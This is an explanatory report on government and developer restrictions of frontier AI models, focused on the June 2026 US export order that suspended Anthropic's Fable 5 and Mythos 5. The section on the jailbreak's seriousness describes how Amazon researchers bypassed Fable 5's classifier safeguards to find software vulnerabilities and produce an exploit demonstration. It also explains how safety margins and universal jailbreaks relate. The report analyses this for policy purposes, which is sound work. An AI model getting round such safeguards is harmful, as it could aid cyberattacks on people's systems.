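# Restricting access to frontier AI models: sudden orders, staged limits and how much notice developers and users get

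## What a release restriction is and how notice is measured

A release restriction is a limit that a government or an AI company places on who may use an AI model, for what purposes, or from what date. The most disputed limits apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, so a limit aimed at one dangerous use often blocks harmless uses too.

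Developers usually announce the withdrawal of an old model weeks or months ahead. On 12 June 2026, however, the US developer Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, would stop working for everyone at once. The reason was a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using them. How much warning people should get is partly a question of values, but it is also one of measurement, because the developer, its resellers and its users can each learn of the same limit at a different time.

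### How people reach a model, and how access ends

Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are hosted, which means the model runs on servers belonging to its developer or to a cloud company, and users do not hold a copy of it. Users send requests through a chat application, through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send them, or through a cloud company that resells access. When Fable 5 went on sale, for instance, Amazon's cloud business AWS (2026) offered it both through Bedrock, a service on Amazon's own infrastructure, and through a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for. Many other people use a model without knowing it, because a company has built it into a help desk or an accounting package.

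*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) uses "hosted access" only for the chat-style interface and counts the API as a separate, somewhat more open level. The difference hardly matters for a cut-off, because either way each request passes through a server that the operator controls. To withdraw the model, the operator changes what that server accepts, and the next request returns an error. Users don't have to cooperate and can't refuse. A reseller adds one short step. In June 2026, Amazon's notice that it was revoking access at Anthropic's request, which the status-tracking site Pingoru copied in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), went up about four hours after Anthropic received the government's letter.

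None of this works with an open-weight model. The weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the weights down, which stops casual users. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people who kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere, and that the developer cannot make sure they install a fix. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangers that emerge after a model's release, leaves out open models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

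A hosted model can also become an open one by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form first, planning to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. Open models also catch up with closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead. Cutting off a hosted frontier model can therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it permanently, though the delay may be valuable.

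### Four kinds of limit

Staged release means opening a model to successively larger groups, with a decision between stages. The developer normally chooses to do this. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Starting small has a practical advantage, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), because the developer can update or withdraw every instance with little disruption while only a few selected businesses have hosted access. A government may also ask for its own stage. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs US agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would let them examine certain models for up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners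 get them. The order states that it creates no power to require a licence. People waiting for a later stage don't lose any access they already had, though some will have planned around a launch date.

A suspension removes access to a model already in use, but access may later be restored. Developers can suspend their own models, and governments can force them to, sometimes under laws that weren't written for AI. The June 2026 directive was an export control. The Commerce Department sent it, according to a US official in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, was written for general-purpose AI models. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one.

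A retirement is a developer's permanent withdrawal of a model on a date it sets, usually in favour of a newer one. According to Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, commercial providers give between two weeks and a year of notice. However, Anthropic could in principle bring back a retired model, because it has committed to preserving the weights. A suspension that is never lifted is in effect a retirement.

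The remaining kind is a rule that applies from a future date. A legislature or regulator publishes an obligation and the date it takes effect. A government can do something similar as a customer by giving its own offices and contractors a date to stop using a product. Everyone, including people who want the date changed, can read it in advance.

Any of these restrictions can be partial. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures short of a shutdown: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests per hour, filtering outputs, removing features, and forbidding high-stakes uses. A developer can also keep a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it. In one of the paper's hypothetical incidents, the company caps requests for most customers but exempts emergency services and energy firms. So when a government or company chooses a full shutdown, it is fair to ask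 why a narrower measure would not have been enough.

### Notice period, compliance window, transition period

The notice period runs from the announcement of a limit to the moment users lose access. The compliance window is how long a developer has after receiving an order or rule before it must obey. A transition period begins only when the rule takes effect, and lets existing products or contracts continue for a while.

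In a hypothetical case, a regulator sends a developer a confidential order on 1 March 2027 to withdraw a model by 31 March. The developer spends three weeks trying to change the regulator's mind, fails, and tells its customers on 22 March. On 31 March it switches the model off for everyone except hospitals with existing contracts, which may keep using it until 30 June.

| Span | From | To | Length |
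|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's compliance window | 1 March | 31 March | 30 days |
| Ordinary customers' notice period | 22 March | 31 March | 9 days |
| Hospitals' transition period | 31 March | 30 June | 91 days |
| Hospitals' notice period | 22 March | 30 June | 100 days |

A newspaper could truthfully say that this order gave 30 days' notice, but most customers would not describe it that way. If the developer had said nothing until the last day, it would still have had 30 days to comply, but its ordinary customers would have had no notice.

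A developer might keep quiet about an order because it hopes to get the order reversed and prefers not to alarm anyone. It may also have no choice. The research firm Forrester warned in *Total Recall*, its advice to corporate clients after the June 2026 order, that a vendor "may be legally barred from giving you notice". The European procedure could also leave customers uninformed, since the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any request to withdraw a model, and the provider's customers are not a party to it.

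At the other extreme, the developer also gets no time to comply or to finish business under way. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department can inform a single company that it now needs a licence. A rule the department published in the Federal Register (2008) clarifies that the company then may not proceed even with an export already in transit.

Notice also tends to get shorter as it passes from one company to the next. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model hears first, and its own customers hear later, if at all, which is why Forrester tells companies to find out which models are used in the software they buy. Kim, who studied how open-source projects replace retired models, found that a warning e-mail to the account that created the access key fails when the account belongs to a contractor. Some programmers learned of a retirement only from the error message. Google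 does not publish the dates on which it announced its retirements, so for Google's models Kim could measure delays after the shutdown but not how much notice came before it.

### The case for speed and the case for delay

If a model can help someone do serious harm, it can still do so throughout the notice period. Nuclear plants, financial markets and lifts have emergency stops for this reason, as O'Brien and colleagues note in arguing that AI developers need to be able to shut a model down fast. A public deadline may add to the danger, because anyone who has found a way past the safeguards then knows how long it will keep working and has a reason to hurry. This argument is reasoned from incentives, and its strength depends on how many people already know of the weakness and whether another model would serve them as well.

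But a sudden shutdown can disrupt the work of people who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues, who favour the capacity for rapid shutdown, concede that using it can break customers' applications and that in some industries this could mean serious economic harm or even deaths. Early withdrawals were easier because little had come to rely on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues expected the problem to worsen as more people adopted the models and put them to more sensitive uses. They recommend preparing fallbacks in advance, such as a less capable model or a human operator.

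*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, argues that people develop settled ways of working with a particular model and that these may not carry over to a fallback, even one that nominally does the same job. Notice helps only those who act on it. Most of the changes Kim traced came after the old model was no longer available, though long notice was associated with fewer late changes.

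The order may also be wrong. A limit that takes effect at once leaves the developer no time to see the evidence, test it and reply, so users bear the disruption before any mistake is corrected. Defenders of speed can answer that suspending a hosted model is at least reversible, whereas a successful attack may not be. Much of the disagreement is about how likely each mistake is and how much of the damage can be undone. A formula can weigh the expected harm of each extra day of access against the disruption that day prevents, but someone still has to estimate both.

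### Estimating what a cut-off costs

Comparing people's work before and during a suspension will not give the cost of disruption, because other things change in the meantime. There may be a public holiday, or a busy season may end. Difference-in-differences deals with this by also following a group that the suspension did not touch, and subtracting that group's change from the change among those who lost the model. With invented figures for the average number of tasks a person finishes in a week:

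| | Week before | Week of suspension | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lost the model | 40 | 34 | −6 |
| People who never used it | 30 | 29 | −1 |

The estimated effect is (34 − 40) − (29 − 30) = −5 tasks a week. The two groups can start from different levels, as they do here, but the method requires that both would have changed by the same amount without the suspension, so that the first group would have gone from 40 to 39. This is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe the 39, so researchers can only check whether the groups were similar and changed in similar ways at other times. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, applies the method to programmers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 and names parallel trends as the study's main assumption.

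The suspension also has to leave the comparison group unaffected. Suppose the people who lost the model switch to the one the comparison group uses and slow it down, so that group finishes 27 tasks instead of 29. The estimate shrinks to −3, even though the suspension has hurt both groups.

Besides parallel trends, *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) lists the condition that nobody acts on the event before it happens. This is a problem for limits that come with notice, because the purpose of notice is to let people act beforehand. If users hear a week ahead and rush to finish 43 tasks instead of 40 before the limit starts, the same calculation gives −8, but part of that loss is work they did early. If they switch to another model early and lose time learning it, they finish fewer tasks than normal in the week before the limit, and the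 estimated loss is too small. Sudden cut-offs are therefore easier to study than announced ones, which makes it harder to show that notice helps.

What people could still use after the cut-off also matters. Hua points out that research on Italy's ChatGPT ban compares having AI with not having it, while the programmers affected in June 2026 still had a somewhat weaker model from the same company. A small effect from losing only the stronger model would not show that losing AI altogether is harmless.

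### Questions for comparing cases

The cases differ in law, in scale and in the danger alleged, so a fair comparison has to put the same questions to each.

- Who ordered the limit, and under what power?
- On what evidence did they act, and had the developer seen it when the limit took effect?
- How much notice did the developer get, and how much did users get?
- How long did the limit last? This can depend on the route. When the June 2026 suspension ended, Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reported Fable 5 back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft still to follow.
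- What exceptions did it allow, and who decided on them?
- What ended it? A court may strike an order down, the developer may fix the fault, the two sides may strike a bargain, or the evidence may fail on a second look. Only some of these endings suggest that the order was a mistake.

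## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody outside the company could use either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

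### From launch to shutdown

The government knew that the launch was coming. Anthropic says that it, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours in the weeks beforehand trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim, also from a source close to Anthropic, that the company had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

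A contract dispute with the Pentagon and a newer quarrel about Glasswing had already damaged relations between Anthropic and the administration. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, which would mean that some officials wanted controls before anyone had found the flaw.

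Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak during the launch week. Amazon, which sells access to Claude and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to people familiar with Amazon. Other accounts of the warning differ. A source quoted by Politico said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and the next morning.

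Officials then spoke with Anthropic for hours on Friday, trying to get it to withdraw Fable 5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and made no commitment, according to the officials in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

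The 90-minute deadline became the best-known detail of the episode, but accounts differ on what it applied to. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* and the law firm Spencer Fane's memo *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) attach it to Lutnick's letter. Axios places it in the 1 pm call, and Herrera and Nolan also place it before the export controls. Their order of events is more detailed and probably right. If so, the deadline applied to a demand made by telephone and expired almost three hours before the letter arrived. The letter itself took effect immediately, according to Anthropic.

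| Span (Eastern time) | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline given by telephone | 1 pm, 12 June | 2:30 pm, 12 June | 90 minutes |
| Compliance window under the letter | 5:21 pm, 12 June | 5:21 pm, 12 June | None |
| Time Anthropic took to switch off both models | 5:21 pm, 12 June | About 10 pm, 12 June | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Users' notice period | Anthropic's announcement that evening | About 10 pm, 12 June | A few hours at most |
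| Mythos 5 unavailable to approved US organisations | 12 June | 26 June at the earliest | About two weeks or more |
| Fable 5 unavailable | 12 June | 1 July | Between 18 and 19 days |

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, but by Thursday Politico was reporting work on a deal. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

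### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to the models, whether that person was abroad or in the United States, and even if the person worked for Anthropic. It did not order the company to shut the models down, and American citizens in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic says it switched the model off for them too because the order applied at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

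A payment card or an internet address gives a rough idea of where a consumer is, but not of their nationality, so Anthropic can't easily distinguish a Brazilian student in a Boston library from the American at the next desk. The problem is harder with business accounts. According to the law firm memo Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the licence requirement could also apply when the model is used through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other software that sends it requests. If a New York bank has built Fable 5 into a program that its staff in Poland also use, Anthropic can see that the requests come from the bank, but only the bank knows who typed them.

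With more time, Anthropic might have managed a narrower restriction. It could have asked business customers to certify that only US citizens and permanent residents would use the model, and restored access for those that did. That would have been slow for Fable 5, and it would have been unclear who was liable for a false certificate at a time when Lutnick was threatening "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The approach would have suited Mythos 5 better, because it had few users and Anthropic had already vetted them. But even a Glasswing partner in California employs foreign engineers, and the 12 June letter would have required both the partner and Anthropic to keep their foreign staff away from the model.

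So Anthropic could probably have partly reopened Mythos 5 within days, but it almost certainly could not have sorted Fable 5's users by nationality that evening. The government may not have welcomed the attempt. *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, a post by one of the reporters covering the dispute, says that when Amodei told Lutnick on Friday that the ban on foreign use meant Anthropic could not offer the model, Lutnick answered "That's the point". If the exchange happened that way, Lutnick wanted the worldwide shutdown, and the wording about foreign nationals was the legal route to it.

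The government could have issued a narrower order, since it later did. The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption was based on employer, so nobody had to check passports. The government could also have exempted allied countries, but Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused such an exemption to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer. The hardest part of the first order to defend is its treatment of Anthropic's staff. Within days, Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, but they were not exempted until two weeks after the order.

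### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how much this would help an attacker.

The fullest public statement of the government's side came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar and still an adviser to it. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks also said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials told reporters that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Fox Business' *Trump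 admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who complained of the company's "recklessness".

In its first statement, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the technique had turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In a fuller account on 30 June, the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Security teams write such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, to understand a flaw and check a repair, but attackers can also use them as a starting point. People familiar with Amazon's concerns had already told Axios that these demonstrations were the main worry (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

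Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given Amazon's researchers anything they could not have got elsewhere. It reports that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. This is the most specific evidence either side has published. Anthropic has the most to lose, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, and neither the Commerce Department nor Amazon has published a result that contradicts it.

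One outside expert who has read the report, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not chosen as a reviewer by a neutral party. The 80 signatories of the open letter included people at Nvidia and Adobe. Their argument that other models have similar abilities supports Anthropic, but most of it doesn't depend on what was in Amazon's report.

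Officials responded only briefly to the comparison with weaker models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the handful of flaws described in Amazon's report mattered less than the model behind the filter. If Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with a filter, then anyone who gets past the filter once, even for a trivial result, has shown that it can be bypassed.

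Anthropic's answer depends on how its filters work. These filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block it when it looks harmful. The company deliberately sets them to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, which includes many harmless ones. Anthropic calls this band of blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can unlock requests within the margin without coming close to unlocking dangerous ones, and the company says Amazon's technique did just that. It also says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. To show that Anthropic was wrong, the government would have needed a case in which the same technique drew out something only a Mythos-class model could do, and it has not published one.

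Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards that help explain why the sides didn't address each other's arguments. A government can act only when a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic argued from the first standard. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act after the capability has spread and can't be taken back. However, the second standard would cover nearly every frontier model if applied consistently, and in June 2026 the government applied it to one company.

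Semafor also reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. The allegation would be important if true, but there is too little evidence to rely on it much.

Whether Amodei "refused" to fix the flaw depends partly on what officials were asking for. By their own account to reporters, he asked for time and information. Someone in a hurry could fairly call that a refusal, though someone without the evidence could call it a reasonable request. An Anthropic source says the company received no warning of a national security concern before that Friday. A government source told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic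 could have paused Fable 5 that afternoon. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were soon insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say there is no known way to build.

### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which puts a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule. US export rules normally work through public lists, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names the goods, software and technology that need a licence for particular destinations. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS usually sends is-informed letters to makers of semiconductors or chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China,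 and often follows up with a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter, by contrast, covered two products and, in effect, every foreigner.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power to impose these interim controls before. Lutnick did not say what had created the risk or, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), why the restrictions were necessary. Gizmodo adds that his letter did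 not mention cybersecurity.

Anthropic could apply through the bureau's ordinary online portal for "individually validated" licences, which the department grants case by case. That was hardly a practical way to keep a product with users all over the world available. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the licence requirement would last until the bureau revised or rescinded it in a later letter.

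The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens controlled source code in Seattle, the law treats the employer as having exported the code to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons under the rule, so reports that referred to all "non-citizens" somewhat overstated its reach.

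A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and most of the legal dispute is about that word. When someone chats with Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the server, and a rival would need them to run a copy.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public, that its legal basis was at least plausible on its face. Rozenshtein distinguished three things the government might have meant to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any use of the running model. The weights fit the export rules best, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users. The outputs fit less clearly. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. Rozenshtein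 doubted that the rules covered all use of the running model, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software over the internet. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that the safeguards were too weak to prevent dangerous outputs, so the legal question would depend on the dispute over the jailbreak.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* could draw on the letter's text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. It finds that the letter doesn't fit Rozenshtein's idea about outputs. Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models by name, and did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help to build. The remaining theory is that access itself counts as an export, but the essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat a prompt and a reply as a release of the model's technology.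 It cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing of the underlying technology.

The essay also rejects a reply the department might make, that using a model amounts to release if enough use can extract the technology. In distillation, a foreign laboratory puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly can't read, even though an engineer with enough labour can work back from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the remote chance of distillation shouldn't count for more than the chance of reverse engineering.

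The two readings differ less than the phrases "plausible" and "a considerable stretch" suggest. Under both, export law can cover model weights but probably not remote use. The letter's publication weakened the reading that Rozenshtein had thought could justify a wider ban. Most practising lawyers also doubt that export law covers remote use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

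The government made a stronger case that the models were dangerous than it did for how it defined the restrictions. Mayer Brown thinks that, given what the models can reportedly do, the finding of a military intelligence risk has some factual basis in the public record. But it calls it unprecedented to use that finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further in a post quoted by Gizmodo, saying the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access at all. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for the public. Trying that on a Friday evening would have been risky, since the letter included criminal penalties. Anthropic said it disagreed but would comply.

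On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the order's procedure in a list sent to Lutnick and published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they read the emerging-technology provision as requiring, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters do not require the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions do. His answer covered is-informed letters in general, but not the extra process the members had asked about.

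Kessler also told the hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had made that evaluation, Kessler pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view fairly, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency over the old safeguards, unless the order relied on a different evaluation or the researchers changed their minds. The department has not published an evaluation that would show which explanation is right.

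### What ended the order

Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made promises about future conduct. The two sides talked daily, and by late June Lutnick was addressing his letters to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead of Amodei. Spencer Fane's lawyers take the change of addressee as a sign that the two sides had found a way to negotiate despite a personal quarrel. Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the letter of 26 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that people close to the talks expected Fable 5 to follow but did not know when.

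The technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic had trained against, so it gives little indication of how well the model would resist a new one. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model fully jailbreak-proof.

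Anthropic says the classifier it added as a fix flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it told users that some of this work would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. It promised to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks but gave no figure for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change was a small nuisance or removed much of Fable 5's value to programmers. The benefit of the fix is also uncertain, because Anthropic says the blocked technique only ever produced routine defensive work that other models would do.

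Anthropic's promises may have mattered as much as the classifier. The letter of 30 June, as quoted by Spencer Fane, lists three: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would tell officials about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help draft a common scale of jailbreak severity. Some of this extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

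It isn't possible to say which part persuaded Lutnick. Fox Business noted that the specific changes or assurances behind the decision were unclear, but the public statement refers to the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that the new safeguards counted. Lutnick never said that the order had been a mistake, even though Anthropic did not accept that the original flaw justified it. A customer had sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, so by the end of the month both sides also had a court case to consider.

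Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers observe that the letter sets no criteria for doing so, provides for no notice, hearing or appeal, and gives Anthropic's customers no protection. In July Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the president's executive order of 2 June, which describes that path as voluntary.

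## What the June 2026 suspension cost users and markets

Most of the people who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Hua measured how the suspension affected the work of one such group, programmers who post their code publicly. The other evidence is weaker because customers and security experts described their losses while asking the government to lift the order, and share prices moved for several reasons at once.

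### Programmers who lost Fable 5

Hua used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Programmers propose changes to a project there by opening a pull request, which somebody can then review and merge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line crediting the model that helped, which let Hua see who was using which model. Hua followed 297 programmers who credited Fable 5 at least once in the three days before the shutdown, and compared them with 8,908 who credited Opus 4.8 between late May and mid-July and never credited Fable 5.

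| Period | Pull requests crediting Fable 5 | Merged within seven days | Opened per programmer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch, 26 May to 9 June | None | 92.7% | 4.8 |
| Fable 5 available, 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% | About 10 |
| Suspension, 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% | 5.0 |
| Fable 5 back, 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% | 5.2 |

The percentages for Fable 5 cover only pull requests that credit a Claude model, while the other two columns cover every pull request these programmers opened. Hua doesn't give a daily count for the launch days, but 9,202 pull requests from 297 people in just over three days is about ten per person per day.

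On those numbers, output halved when Fable 5 went offline, but losing the model probably wasn't the reason. The launch days were all weekdays, people were trying something new, and Hua had picked these programmers because they were active then. They opened slightly more pull requests during the suspension than before the launch, so their output hadn't fallen below normal, and it hardly rose when Fable 5 came back. Hua couldn't confirm this against the comparison group because that group's output fell throughout, partly as a result of how Hua had sampled it.

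In the main estimate, Hua uses difference-in-differences and finds that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged into the project within seven days, by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Fable 5 may have made no difference, or it may have raised the rate by as much as four points. A gain that size would be large, because only about 8% of the group's pull requests missed the seven-day mark during the suspension, and 4.3 more points would have meant roughly half of those merged in time.

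As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before the launch. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the estimate should be zero if the two groups were otherwise changing by the same amount. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). This is statistically compatible with zero but larger than the main estimate, so a small real effect of Fable 5 would be hard to tell from ordinary drift.

Other ways of doing the calculation mostly gave similar results. The only variant with a statistically significant result gave every programmer equal weight, regardless of output, and included work that credited no model. It put the gain at 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). One borderline result isn't surprising among so many variants. Still, Hua allows that a typical programmer may have gained a few points more than the main estimate, which gives the most weight to the most prolific programmers.

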